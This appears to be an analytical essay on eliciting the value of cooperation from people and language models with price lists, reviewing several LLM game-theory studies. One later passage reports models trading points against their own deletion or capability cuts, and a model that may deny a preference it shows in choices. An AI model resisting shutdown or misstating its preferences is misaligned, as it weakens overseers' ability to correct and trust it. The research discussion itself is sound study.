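The simplest useful case has ρ = 1 and κ = 2, so that Ann cares about the square root of the others' total earnings. An extra pound for them then matters less to her the more they already have, as Goeree and colleagues had also found. In the first version, a decisive vote raises the others' total from £3 to £6, and its square root by 0.72. In the 50p version, the total rises from £4.50 to £6 and the root by 0.33. In the £2 version, the total rises from £6 to £12 and the root by 1.01. Ann stands to lose £1, 50p and £2 respectively if cooperation fails, so the root rises by 0.72, 0.66 and 0.51 per pound at risk. The cooperation rates of 70, 59 and 44 per cent fall in the same order.

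The working paper's general conditions for this result contain a mistake. Raising C to 50p halves what the other cooperators lose when the group fails, but it also halves what Ann loses, and Konovalov and colleagues leave out the second change. They conclude that any positive κ can explain the lower cooperation in the 50p version, and that explaining the £2 version requires κ to exceed ρ. With κ = 2 and ρ = 1.5, both conditions hold, yet the corrected formula predicts more cooperation in the 50p version than in the first version.

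It is also doubtful that there is a payoff effect to explain. Only 14 people, in two groups, played for £2. In the first round, 71 per cent of them cooperated, the same as in the £1 version. If higher stakes had made people less willing to cooperate, that first-round rate should have been lower, although with so few people the true rate could be anywhere from about 42 to 92 per cent.

The gap opened only after players began to see how many others were cooperating. Both £2 groups reached four cooperators in the first round, and together they did so in 11 of their 20 rounds. This would happen if one group succeeded in all ten rounds and the other only in the first, so the fall to 44 per cent could come largely from a single group.

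Changing expectations can produce such a collapse without any change in preferences. If a bad round lowers Ann's estimate of the others' cooperation from 70 to 50 per cent, the weight she needs rises from 0.13 to 0.37. She may then start playing safe, which makes the next round worse. The standard model rules out payoff effects only if expectations are the same in every version.

Individual choices differed statistically significantly between the £1 and £2 versions, but not between the £1 and 50p versions. Konovalov and colleagues also report highly significant differences in how often groups succeeded. However, members of a group influence one another, and statistical tests that allow for this are unreliable with so few groups. A single round played by many more groups would give a clearer answer, because players could not react to one another.

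If the smaller fall in the 50p version is real, the standard model with errors can explain it. Suppose players care enough about others to favour the group option, but choose according to the logit rule. Halving both the cost and the gain brings the options closer in value, so choices move towards 50 per cent. If the rate is 70 per cent in the first version, it should be 60 per cent in the 50p version, close to the observed 59. The same model predicts that doubling the stakes would raise the rate to 84 per cent, and only the result from the two £2 groups contradicts this explanation.

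### A price list for the group option

An experimenter could find out why people cooperate in this game by offering Ann a list of choices in which the bonus for taking the safe option rises with each row. In every row, the group option pays £1 if at least three of the others cooperate and nothing otherwise, while the safe option pays £1 plus the bonus. The other six play the ordinary game and do not see her list. The experimenter tells her that 70 per cent of earlier players cooperated. Ann's switching price is now the highest bonus she turns down.

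In the solo version, a computer picks six earlier players at random. The group option pays Ann £1 if at least three of them cooperated and nothing otherwise, so it has the same 7 per cent chance of failing. Those players have already received their money, so nobody else gains from her choice.

Both lists should start below zero, with rows in which the safe option pays less than £1. Someone who wants only money will take a 7 per cent risk of losing £1 if the safe option pays at least 7p less than £1. Her switching price is therefore −7p in both versions, which a list starting at zero could not record.

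If a is the weight Ann puts on the others' earnings and she judges uncertain sums by their average, her prices in pence are

P(group) = 56a − 7

P(solo) = −7

The difference, V, is 56a, so the risk to her own money cancels out. For the four players from the first section, the prices to the nearest penny might be:

| Player | Switching price in the group version | Switching price in the solo version | V |
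|---|---|---|---|
| Valuer (a = 1/2) | 21p | −7p | 28p |
| Indifferent | 0p | 0p | 0p |
| Confused | 21p | 21p | 0p |
| Default | Top of the list | Top of the list | Unknown, but looks like 0p |

The indifferent player treats a 7 per cent risk as no risk, so he takes the safe option as soon as it pays a penny more. The confused player thinks the group option pays £1.30 when it succeeds. The default player never takes the safe option.

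The list should extend well above 49p, the highest bonus that someone who cares equally about her own and others' earnings would turn down. A player who refuses more than that must either have another reason to cooperate or not be looking at the bonus.

A habit that a small bonus can override is harder to detect. Suppose a player habitually chooses the group option when other people are involved, unless the bonus for playing safe is more than 5p, but looks after his own money when he is alone. His price is 5p with others and −7p alone, so his V is 12p, the same as for someone who values a stranger's pound at about 22p.

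To separate them, the experimenter can ask each player for a different list for each possible number of other cooperators, as in the strategy method. If exactly three others cooperate, the valuer in the table should turn down bonuses of up to £1.50 to bring the others £1 each. If four or more do, her cooperation would not raise their earnings, so she should accept even a 1p bonus. The player with the habit turns down 5p in both cases. A conditional cooperator might also turn down money when all six others cooperate, because she wants to do what they do even when it doesn't affect their earnings.

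## Do AI agents respond to the stakes or cooperate by default?

A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can play any game that an experimenter can describe in words. The experimenter gives the model a prompt containing the rules and the history of play, then reads the model's choice from its reply. Models often cooperate in such games but, as with people, the choice alone does not show why. Recent experiments have found that some models cooperate just as much when cooperating helps nobody.

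In many of these experiments, every player in a group is a copy of the same model. Suppose a group needs 120 units and six copies give 20 each. The model may have weighed what it would give up against the risk of falling short. Or it may divide any target by the number of players and give the result, whatever is at risk. Either way, the group would reach the target every time, so the results would look the same.

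Copies may also have a reason to cooperate that strangers lack. If two copies playing the £2 game are bound to make the same choice, they can only end up with £8 each or £4 each, so a model that aims only to earn money might still pay. The prompt's description of the partner can also affect cooperation. *The AI in the Mirror* (2025) reports that models in a repeated public goods game contributed different amounts depending on whether they were told they were playing against another AI agent or against themselves.

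### A game with an adjustable risk

Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) varied the stakes in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*. Six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, every player privately puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool, then sees what the others put in. If the pool reaches 120, the players keep what they have left; otherwise they all lose it with probability p. The students in the first section's threshold game played by the same rules, and when p was 10 per cent, none of their groups reached the target.

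An equal share of the target is 20 units, or 2 per round. If everyone pays it, each player ends with 20. If nobody pays anything, each ends with 40(1 − p) on average. Reaching the target therefore leaves the group better off only when p is above one half.

A payment cannot raise the payer's earnings or anyone else's when p is zero, because missing the target then has no consequences, or when the outcome is settled because the pool has already reached 120 or can no longer get there. Neither caution nor concern for others explains a payment in these cases. These situations resemble the solo version of Ann's list.

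Huynh and colleagues tested one model from each of five companies, choosing the kind that a firm might run in large numbers. They ran 3,950 games. In 550 of them, six copies of one model played together at eleven levels of risk from 0 to 1. In another 1,000, one model played with five scripted partners. In some of these games the partners always paid 0, so the pool could never reach the target, and in others they always paid 4, so it reached the target without the model's help. In both cases the outcome was usually settled after six rounds.

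The table shows the average number of units each player paid.

| Model | Copies, zero risk | Copies, risks of 10–100% | Games in which copies reached the target | Paid after the target was out of reach | Paid after the pool had reached it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 20.6–21.6 | 98% | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 20.0 | 100% | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 19.7–20.1 | 70% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
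| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 18.0–18.9 | 2% | 12.1 | 8.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 28.6–39.9 | 100% | 11.1 | 16.2 |

Four of the five models contributed at zero risk, and about as much as at other risk levels. GPT-5.6 Luna contributed nothing at zero risk and about 20 units at every other level.

Claude Haiku and Gemini contributed even when the risk was zero, but they almost stopped once the outcome was settled. A model that put in 2 units every round regardless would not have stopped. The two models' play fits a rule of getting the pool to 120 whether or not anything depends on it. An experimenter who tested only settled outcomes might have concluded instead that both models respond to what their contributions achieve.

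Qwen and Grok kept contributing in both situations. Some of this could be bad arithmetic, because the prompt listed every past contribution but not the running total. But arithmetic errors do not explain the contributions at zero risk, where no addition is needed.

### What the success rate hides

Gemini and Grok both reached the target in every game, but the Gemini players kept half of their units and the Grok players kept very few. Grok's groups typically reached the target of 120 in the seventh round and then continued to contribute.

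Qwen's groups failed for a different reason. The players usually paid 2 units in each of the first nine rounds, which brought the pool to 108, and then 95 per cent of them paid nothing in the last round. At a risk of 90 per cent, six players who all do this end with 2.2 units each on average, instead of the 20 they would have kept if each had paid 2 more. Qwen's players skipped the last payment as often when the group needed it as when it didn't, so they seem to have been reacting to which round it was.

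Some weaknesses appeared only when different models played together. Six Geminis always reached the target, but five Geminis and one Qwen reached it in only 11 of 30 games. Gemini's groups paid exactly the 120 needed, so a single missing payment made them miss the target. Claude Haiku's groups paid slightly more than needed and reached the target in all 30 games with one Qwen.

Earnings are also a poor guide to how well a model responds to the stakes. Within a group, the member who pays least earns most, even if the group fails. Huynh and colleagues calculated what would happen if agents tended to copy whichever model was earning more. In a population of six, this copying favoured Qwen. At a risk of 90 per cent, groups would then have reached the target in 47 per cent of games, compared with 76 per cent if every model had been equally common. In a population of 30 that mixed at random, Gemini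 did best at moderate and high risk.

### Does a flat response to risk show indifference to the stakes?

Apart from Grok, the models paid almost the same at a risk of 10 per cent as at 90. Huynh and colleagues compare this with the best plan for all six players together, which is to pay nothing when the risk is below one half. But a player chooses only her own payments. If she expects the other five to pay 20 each, her 20 units decide whether the group succeeds. At risk p, paying them instead of keeping everything will, on average, cost her 20 − 40p units and raise the others' combined earnings by 100p.

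| Risk | Average cost of paying 20 | Average gain to the other five | Weight on others needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20 | 0 | No weight is enough |
| 10% | 16 | 10 | 1.60 |
| 20% | 12 | 20 | 0.60 |
| 30% | 8 | 30 | 0.27 |
| 40% | 4 | 40 | 0.10 |
| 50% | 0 | 50 | 0 |

Someone who valued other people's units at 60 per cent of her own would therefore pay 20 at every risk of 20 per cent or more, and would look just as unresponsive as the models. To pay 20 at a risk of 10 per cent, she would have to value other people's units more than her own.

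Caution can explain payments even at a 10 per cent risk. Paying leaves a player with a certain 20, while keeping everything leaves her with 40 nine times out of ten and nothing otherwise. Huynh and colleagues calculate that she would prefer the certain 20 only if her coefficient of relative risk aversion, a standard measure of caution, were at least 0.85, which they call strong risk aversion. Neither explanation works at zero risk, so payments there are much better evidence of a default than the flat level of payments at higher risks.

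### Right answers and unchanged play

Huynh and colleagues also checked whether the models could work out which choices gave the highest payoff. They repeated some games at risks of 10, 50 and 90 per cent and questioned one player in separate prompts, so the answers could not affect its play. All five models answered every question about the rules correctly.

Another question asked the models which of two plans for the whole game had the higher average payoff. In one, the player pays 2 units every round, the group succeeds and she ends with 20. In the other, she pays nothing, the group fails and she keeps 40 unless disaster strikes. Paying nothing has the higher average payoff when the risk of disaster is 10 per cent, paying does at 90 per cent, and the two are equal at 50 per cent. Claude Haiku was right every time, Gemini 99 per cent of the time, GPT-5.6 Luna 84 per cent and Grok 46 per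 cent. Qwen always answered that paying nothing had the higher payoff, so it was right a third of the time.

When the risk was 10 per cent, 97 per cent of the answers from Claude Haiku, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna in rounds one and five were that keeping units would earn more than contributing them. Yet the players that gave those answers contributed 20.1 units on average, compared with 20.3 when the risk was 90 per cent.

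This gap makes confusion about the payoffs a less likely explanation for these three models, but it does not distinguish between the remaining explanations. A player who values cooperating and a cautious player who prefers the certain 20 both know that cooperating costs them money, and both cooperate anyway. A player following a default might also answer correctly, because the question sets out the two plans to compare and the request for a move doesn't. Huynh and colleagues did not ask the question at zero risk, where a correct answer followed by a payment would have been harder to explain.

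### What happens when the prompt states a goal?

In the £2 game, players could be indifferent because they did not treat the sums on the screen as money. A language model receives no money, and the usual prompt in this experiment never stated what a player should aim for. The prompt did contain some hints: the name "climate account" for the pool, a statement that the group "must" reach the target, and two mentions of a payment of 2 units per round.

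The models still paid without these hints. When the two mentions of an equal split were removed, no model paid noticeably less, and Qwen's average rose from about 18 to 35 units. When neutral wording replaced the climate account and the "must", the same four models still paid at zero risk. But wording could change how much a model paid. When Huynh and colleagues reworded the whole prompt without changing the rules, one version cut Grok's average from 35 to 21 units.

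They then added an opening paragraph to the neutral prompt. It described a paid economics experiment and told the player that only its own final cash payoff mattered and that there were no right or wrong answers. The table again gives average units paid per player.

| Model | Neutral prompt, zero risk | Own cash as goal, zero risk | Own cash as goal, 10% risk | Own cash as goal, 90% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
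| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.0 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 19.9 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.4 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.1 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 39.8 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

Claude Haiku and Gemini almost stopped paying at zero risk, although the new paragraph did not explain how payments affect earnings. Both models could evidently work out that paying was wasteful once the prompt gave them a reason to save units. Their earlier payments look more like those of the indifferent player, who doesn't care about the units he gives up, than those of someone who pays regardless of the cost. Grok's payments hardly changed, as expected of a default player.

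The paragraph did not make most models weigh the size of the risk. Claude Haiku and Gemini still paid about 20 units when the risk was 10 per cent, where keeping everything earns more on average. Only GPT-5.6 Luna paid little at low risk and a full share at high risk.

Huynh and colleagues tried only one wording of the goal, and it made the goal both explicit and selfish. A prompt that told each player to maximise the group's earnings would separate these effects, because at zero risk the group also does best if nobody pays. If payments disappeared under that prompt too, the models would have needed an explicit goal, but not necessarily a selfish one.

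### Giving to a public good that returns nothing

An older model, GPT-3.5, had already failed a similar test. In *How Far Are We on the Decision-Making of LLMs?*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) had ten copies of it play a public goods game for 20 rounds, with 20 tokens each per round. They multiplied the contributions by a factor R and divided the result equally among the ten players. Each token contributed therefore returned a fifth of a token to each player when R was 2, and nothing when R was 0.

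GPT-3.5 contributed similar amounts at every value of R, including 0. Huang and colleagues attribute this to a failure to understand the rules. But they did not check whether the model could state what a token would return, so it could also have been contributing by default. When the prompt told GPT-3.5 to act as a selfish and greedy assistant, it contributed slightly more than usual, although the difference was well within the variation between runs. Asking it to think step by step reduced its contributions.

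Gemini-1.5-Pro did the opposite in the same game, contributing nothing whether R was 0, 0.5, 1, 2 or 4. Huang and colleagues gave it a perfect score of 100. But in a group of ten, a player gains from contributing only when R is above 10, so a model that always keeps its tokens would have scored the same as one that works out what is best for itself. To tell the two apart, the experimenters would have had to raise R above 10, which would have turned the game into an aligned version.

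Llama-3.1-70B showed some sign of responding to the stakes, scoring about 95 when R was 1 or less and 83 when R was 4 (lower scores mean larger contributions). Raising R from 1 to 4 increases what the others gain from each contributed token but also lowers the contributor's net cost from 0.9 to 0.6 tokens, so concern for others is only one possible reason.

### Models that defect

More recent models don't all cooperate by default. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on four social dilemmas, including a prisoner's dilemma in which a player can give up 1 unit so that the other player gains 2. All six defected throughout when they played a dilemma once, with nothing to support cooperation. This held for large and small models, with or without reasoning (writing out intermediate steps before answering).

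Tewolde and colleagues then added mechanisms that can make cooperating in a player's own interest. In some versions, the same players met repeatedly, or new partners could see how a player had behaved before. In others, players could hand their decision to a mediator whose plan everyone knew, or sign a contract that set payments between them based on what each did. Contracts and mediators produced the most cooperation. Repetition was much less effective when partners changed.

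These models cooperated more when their incentives changed, so they were not defecting by default. However, the results don't show what the models would do without instructions. Tewolde and colleagues remark that models recognise the benefits of cooperation under these mechanisms "even when instructed with selfish goals", which suggests that the prompts supplied the motive. If so, the models defected in the plain dilemma partly because they were following the prompt.

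*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) compared 25 models from seven companies across 826,990 decisions in 38 games. Cooperation ranged from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. People cooperate about 37 per cent of the time in single-round prisoner's dilemmas, according to earlier research the paper cites. The paper's sample prompt for a ten-round prisoner's dilemma labels the options J and F, lists the points and past moves, and doesn't state a goal.

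Affonso concludes that the company behind a model is the best predictor of how much the model cooperates. It is a rough predictor, because models from the same company differ widely. Anthropic's models cooperated 39 to 72 per cent of the time, Google's 8 to 57 and OpenAI's 1.5 to 54. Google's newer models cooperated more than its older ones. The 33-fold fall in cooperation he reports at OpenAI is from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Nano, but the larger and more recent GPT-5.4 cooperated 48 per cent of the time.

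### Can the opposite results be reconciled?

Some of the disagreement comes from differences between the games. In Affonso's ten-round games, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time up to round nine and never in round ten. In the last round, a selfish player has no reason to keep the other player cooperating. The same is true in a game played only once, so it isn't surprising that the Gemini 3 models Tewolde and colleagues tested defected in one. The models in both experiments may be responding to whether more rounds will follow, rather than cooperating by default in one and defecting by default in the other.

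This can't explain every model. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 still cooperated in about 57 per cent of last rounds, and GPT-5 Nano almost never cooperated in any round. Affonso suggests that Opus may treat cooperation as worthwhile in itself, but he acknowledges that the models may not reason backwards from the end of the game. Unlike a payment at zero risk, cooperating in a last round helps the other player, so it is consistent with either valuing cooperation or habit. Testing a last round in which cooperating didn't benefit the partner would help to separate the two.

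The stated goal explains another part, as the results for Claude Haiku and Gemini at zero risk show. But under the same selfish instruction, Claude Haiku, Gemini and Grok contributed at least 19 units at 10 per cent risk, so a selfish goal does not make every model defect. Huynh and colleagues' game also gives selfish players a reason to contribute when the risk is high, whereas defecting is the dominant strategy in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma. None of these experiments varied the goal, the game and the model together, so we can't say how much each one matters.

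### Do reasoning models give less?

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had models play a repeated public goods game in which players could join an institution that let them reward or punish each other. Llama-3.3-70B, a model without a separate reasoning stage, contributed about 90 per cent. OpenAI's o1 and o3 series, which reason before they answer, averaged about 40 per cent. Most reasoning models also avoided the institution. Their written reasoning included statements that free-riding was the best way to maximise personal gain.

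Llama and the o-series differ in much more than reasoning, since different companies trained them on different data. Affonso's results include a closer comparison between Gemini 2.5 Flash, which cooperated 28.5 per cent of the time, and its reasoning version, which cooperated 26.5 per cent of the time, so reasoning made little difference there. The six models in the experiment by Tewolde and colleagues all defected in the plain dilemmas, so reasoning could not have reduced cooperation further.

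Where reasoning does reduce contributions, the models may be showing less concern for others or just making fewer pointless payments. Qwen and Grok, the two models that paid most after the outcome was settled, both ran without a reasoning mode. If reasoning removed those payments, nobody would be worse off. In some public goods games, people still contribute about half as much when no other person can benefit, so a contribution rate of 90 per cent isn't necessarily more generous than one of 40 per cent. To tell which explanation is right, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues would have to repeat their game with contributions that return nothing to anyone.

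### Human averages without human players

A group of models can also match people on average while its members behave quite differently from individual people. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026) recreated an experiment in which hundreds of people played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours in a network. Two neighbours who both cooperated earned 7 points each, a lone defector earned 10, and everyone else earned nothing.

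The researchers tried nine models on a grid of 625 players with four neighbours each. Cooperation varied widely between models, and they chose the one closest to the human data, Llama 4, for the rest of the study. As in the human groups, cooperation fell early and then levelled off. People on the grid had cooperated in 37 per cent of rounds on average, and the Llama players in 29 per cent.

Individual cooperation rates varied much more among people than among the Llama players, with standard deviations of 17 and 7 percentage points respectively. When connections on the grid changed every round, the figures were 21 and 5. Some people cooperated often and others rarely, whereas most of the Llama players stayed close to the average. The Llama players also reacted differently from people to what their neighbours had just done.

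Replacing a fifth of the Llama players with players who chose at random made the group's round-by-round fluctuations on the fixed networks look more human, but it did not correct how the remaining players responded to their neighbours. Because the researchers had selected Llama 4 for its average, its similarity to the human average is weaker evidence than the mismatch between individuals. The narrow spread also means that a sample of six hundred copies of one model can't stand in for six hundred different people.

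### Why none of these results is a price

GPT-5.6 Luna came closest to responding to the stakes. It paid nothing at zero risk and 20 units at a risk of 10 per cent. A cautious player who cared about nobody else could have made the same change, because raising the risk from zero also put Luna's own savings in danger. The 20-unit difference may therefore include more than the value of cooperating. Ann's two lists avoid this problem because, in her solo version, her own prospects stay the same and only Ben's gain disappears.

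The 20 units also show how much Luna contributed, not how much it would have to give up before it stopped cooperating. Each unit contributed to the pool always meant giving up exactly one unit, and Huynh and colleagues didn't raise that amount to find the point where Luna would stop. The last-round results have the same limitation. In round ten of Affonso's sample game, a player who cooperates with a cooperating partner gives up 2 points and adds 3 to the partner's score. Claude Opus cooperated in more than half of last rounds, but nobody tested whether it would still do so if it had to give up 1 point or 4, or if its partner stood to gain nothing.

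Zero-stakes tests can therefore show that a model cooperates regardless of what its cooperation achieves, as they did for Grok. A model that passes has responded to something in the stakes, which could be its own payoff, the other players' payoffs or an instruction in the prompt. Measuring how much it would give up for the other players would require a series of prices, like those on Ann's lists, with the model's own prospects held fixed.

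## Can the value of cooperating be elicited from an AI agent?

An experimenter can give Ann's price lists to a language model as easily as to a person. The answers would show whether the model cooperates less when cooperating costs more, and more when others gain more, but not whether anything inside the model amounts to caring about the other player. No published experiment appears to have given a model both lists, though researchers have tried most parts of such an experiment.

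### Two meanings of "genuine"

People who ask whether a model's cooperation is genuine may be asking about its behaviour or about a motive inside the system. Cooperation is genuine in the behavioural sense if it depends on how much the model gives up and how much others gain, and stops when nobody gains. A motive would be an internal state that represents the other player's gain as worth having and leads the model to give something up for it.

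Suppose one model works out what Ben would gain and weighs that against the cost. Another has learned how people answered thousands of similar questions and gives the typical answer. If both pay up to £3 in the dilemma and nothing in the solo version, V is £3 for both, even though they reach their answers differently.

A choice experiment can show only that an agent values cooperation in the behavioural sense. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) defines a preference as a disposition to choose one thing over another, and takes no position on whether models experience anything. The methods in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) help separate a model's mistaken beliefs from its unwanted preferences, but they too describe behaviour, not the mechanism behind it. Experiments on people have the same limit, but we are readier to credit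 Ann with a motive because we know from our own case what usually lies behind such choices, and we have no such guide to a language model.

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) estimated from a model's choices how highly it ranked various outcomes. They then fitted a linear probe, a simple formula that predicts these rankings from the model's internal activity while it reads about an outcome. In larger models, the probe predicted choices almost as well as the estimates based on the choices themselves. The internal activity therefore contains information about the rankings, but the model may not use it when it chooses. To find out, researchers would have to alter that part of the activity and see whether the choices changed to match.

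### What changes when the player is a language model

A model has nothing to spend money on, so if a prompt says that cooperating costs £2, the amount matters only as far as the prompt or the model's training makes it matter. An experimenter can state a goal or make cooperating require something other than money. Wang and colleagues had 20 models choose between tasks and carry out the ones they chose. Given a shorter and a longer version of the same task, models chose the shorter one more often if the task was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than if it was creative, such as inventing metaphors. The difference was larger in more capable models. So an experimenter could require a model to sort a set number of words in order to help Ben, at least for models that avoid such work. But a requirement of 40 words would not be comparable between two models if one avoids sorting less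 than the other.

Repeating a question is much easier with a model than with Ann, who remembers her earlier answers and may copy them or drift towards the middle of the list. The experimenter can put each price to a model in a separate call, with no record of the others. The experimenter also doesn't need to draw one row at random, so a question about £3 can be about giving up £3 for certain.

However, a hundred calls with the same prompt show only how much the model's answers to that prompt vary, so they are not equivalent to asking a hundred people. If the switching price is £3 with one wording and £1 with another, making ten thousand more calls will not remove the difference.

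The answers vary because a model normally picks each word, or part of a word, at random, with probabilities based on internal scores. Buchanan and Foster (2026) point out in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* that economists use the same rule to describe human choices with random error. If a model must answer with a single label, its choice follows the logit rule from the first section. The score for keeping minus the score for paying replaces the cost, and the temperature τ, which controls how random the output is, replaces μ.

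In models whose internal workings are public, the experimenter can read the scores directly instead of estimating them from repeated calls.

A model's cooperation rate depends on the sampling temperature, τ, which gives the experimenter a good reason to report the switching price instead. This is the cost at which the model pays half the time. Suppose a model's score for paying exceeds its score for keeping by 2 × (3 − c), where c is the cost in pounds. At a cost of £2, it pays in 98 per cent of calls when τ is 0.5, 88 per cent when τ is 1, and 73 per cent when τ is 2. The switching price is £3 at all three temperatures. If the model writes out its reasoning first, the temperature also affects the reasoning, so the switching price may change too.

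The order of the options matters too. Buchanan and Foster tested 12 models on investments with different returns and risks. The models ranked the investments consistently, but the value a model attached to an option could change when the option moved to another place on the menu or when a third, plainly worse option was added. These shifts rarely changed a choice unless the model was close to indifferent, but a model is by definition indifferent at its switching price.

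Wang and colleagues found large position effects in several models. They called a bias strong if it would make a model choose the option in one position at least 76 per cent of the time when the two options were otherwise equal. In the example above, such a bias would raise the switching price from £3 to £3.58 if paying came first and lower it to £2.42 if paying came second. The error cancels out if each order is used equally often.

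A model may also recognise that it is in an experiment. Wang and colleagues think this matters less in their study than in most, because it was far from obvious which task was the "right" choice. That argument would not help much with a prisoner's dilemma, because anyone who recognises the game also knows which choice looks nicer.

### What have researchers elicited so far?

Mazeika and colleagues asked 23 models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, ranging from receiving a kayak to an asteroid hitting the Earth. They presented every pair in both orders. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. The researchers used similar choices about different numbers of people to calculate exchange rates between lives. They found that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life,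 though it may deny any such preference when asked directly.

Mazeika and colleagues also used a method close to a price list. They had models choose between $1,000 now and a larger or smaller sum after a delay of up to five years, then estimated the later sum that each model treated as equal to $1,000 now. They left out of the main analysis the models whose answers did not form a consistent curve, so the published curves make models look more consistent than they are.

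*Beyond Mimicry* (Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck, 2025) came closer still. A model chose 1, 2 or 3 and received that many points, and the prompt gave maximising points as its goal. In five versions, choosing 3 also had an unwelcome consequence, such as deletion or a cut in computing capacity, on a scale from 0 (none) to 10. In a sixth, choosing 2 brought free time instead. The study tested eight models, with 50 separate calls at each step of each scale. Ann's list varied the money, but this study kept the points fixed and raised the harm, so the switching point is the amount of harm at which a model stops taking the extra point. For deletion, the switching point was 4.5 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 3.9 for GPT-4o.

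The size of the consequence had a statistically significant effect in 23 of the 48 combinations of model and consequence. Mikaelson and colleagues counted only five as coherent trade-offs, and 26 as no trade-off at all. Both counts probably understate how responsive the models are. A trade-off was coherent only if the model's rate of choosing 3 never moved the wrong way from one step in size to the next, so one stray answer out of 50 could disqualify it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from always choosing 3 to never choosing it as restrictions on its capabilities grew, yet this counted as a weak trade-off. A model that chose 3 throughout may simply have been following the instruction to maximise points.

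According to the fitted curves, GPT-4o chose 3 points only about a tenth of the time when the shutdown attached to that choice was graded 0, and about as rarely when the free time attached to 2 points was graded 0. It usually gave up a point even when doing so avoided no penalty or earned no reward, presumably because of the words in the prompt.

### How consistent are the values?

Mazeika and colleagues repeated their questions to GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini in seven languages, with typing errors, with different phrasings and labels, and in the middle of long software logs. The rankings correlated highly across all these variations. But the outcomes ranked were as far apart as a kayak and an asteroid, so the correlation could stay high even if the gap between two similar outcomes shifted a lot. A price list consists of similar outcomes, and the results of Buchanan and Foster suggest that the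 gaps between them do shift.

Wang and colleagues also found that more capable models had fewer cycles when choosing between questions to answer. The trend weakened when they left out models with strong position effects. It nearly disappeared for choices between work assignments.

A model's consistent choices may not predict its behaviour in other tasks. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, elicited rankings of outcomes from seven models and used them to predict 94.4 per cent of held-out choices correctly. They then asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition, and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. Judges who had not seen the promise compared entries written for an outcome the model ranked highly with entries written for one it ranked low. The entry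 written for the higher-ranked outcome won 51.2 per cent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance.

The models could have done better work, since an added appeal to make an effort improved it in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task. They also responded to the sponsor, because their work for plainly harmful causes was worse than their work with no cause attached. Perhaps they did not believe the promise, or perhaps a preference between two outcomes has little effect on how a model writes. Either way, a model that would give up £3 for Ben on a price list might not work any harder for him.

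### An investment game in disguise

In October 2026, De Melo, Feng and colleagues published *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, an experiment that addressed several of these problems. It presented a prisoner's dilemma as an investment game with two projects, green and blue. Each player gets 5 points if both choose green and 3 if both choose blue. If they differ, the one who chose blue gets 7 and the other gets 2. Green is the cooperative choice, but the instructions never call it that. Before playing 20 rounds with a scripted partner, each model correctly answered every quiz question on the rules, anonymity, partners' reputations and how the experiment matched players.

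The disguise stops a model from reacting to words like "cooperate" or to the name of a famous game. The quizzes rule out a misreading of the rules, but a model can know the rules and still fail to use them. To test for this, de Melo and colleagues added an aligned version, in which green earned 8 or 7 points and blue 7 or 3, depending on the partner. Three older models (Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o) chose green about 60 per cent of the time. Claude 3.5 explained one choice of blue by claiming that blue guaranteed 7 points. Three newer models that reason before answering chose green every time.

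Other sources of error remain. Because green stands for cooperating in both games, a preference for green would look like cooperation in one and understanding in the other. Such a preference can't fully explain the newer models' choices, since they chose green in only 18 per cent of rounds against exploitative partners, but swapping the colours would show how much it matters. A model can still recognise the dilemma from its four payoffs. The prompt also promised tickets for a $30 lottery, as in an earlier experiment with people, although winning could have no consequence for a model.

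Cooperation in the last round is the clearest evidence of a preference, because it can no longer influence the partner. With generous partners, Claude 4.6 always cooperated in that round and GPT-5.2 never did. Gemini 3 always or usually cooperated if the partner had a good reputation, and less often if the partner had a bad one. A player who expects the partner to choose green gives up 2 points by also choosing green, and brings the partner 3. This is the same trade-off as in Affonso's sample game, and de Melo and colleagues tested no others.

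In *Do Large Language Models Learn Human-Like Strategic Preferences?*, Roberts, Moore and Fisher (2024) disguised the dilemma as two people sharing an air conditioner, and rotated the labels and their order. Three of the four models favoured cooperating. When a life-support system replaced the air conditioner, all four leaned towards self-interest. Roberts and colleagues attribute the change to the higher stakes, but the story changed as well. They would have had to keep the story the same and change only the numbers to isolate the effect of the stakes.

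### A protocol

An experimenter could combine these controls with Ann's lists as follows.

1. **State a goal.** The prompt tells the model to treat the money it earns as valuable, and leaves it to decide whether anything else matters. It should not say that the model is playing on behalf of a client, because a model that keeps the money might then be loyal to the client and not indifferent to Ben.
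2. **Check comprehension.** In separate calls, the experimenter asks what each player would earn from each pair of choices, which choice earns the model more, and whether its choice can affect its partner's.
3. **Disguise and rotate.** The options are two projects with made-up names. Each name stands for cooperating in half of the calls, and each option comes first in half of them.
4. **Vary the cost.** Each call offers one cost, from −£1 (the experimenter pays the model to cooperate) to £10 in £1 steps. The model starts with £20, so it can afford every price.
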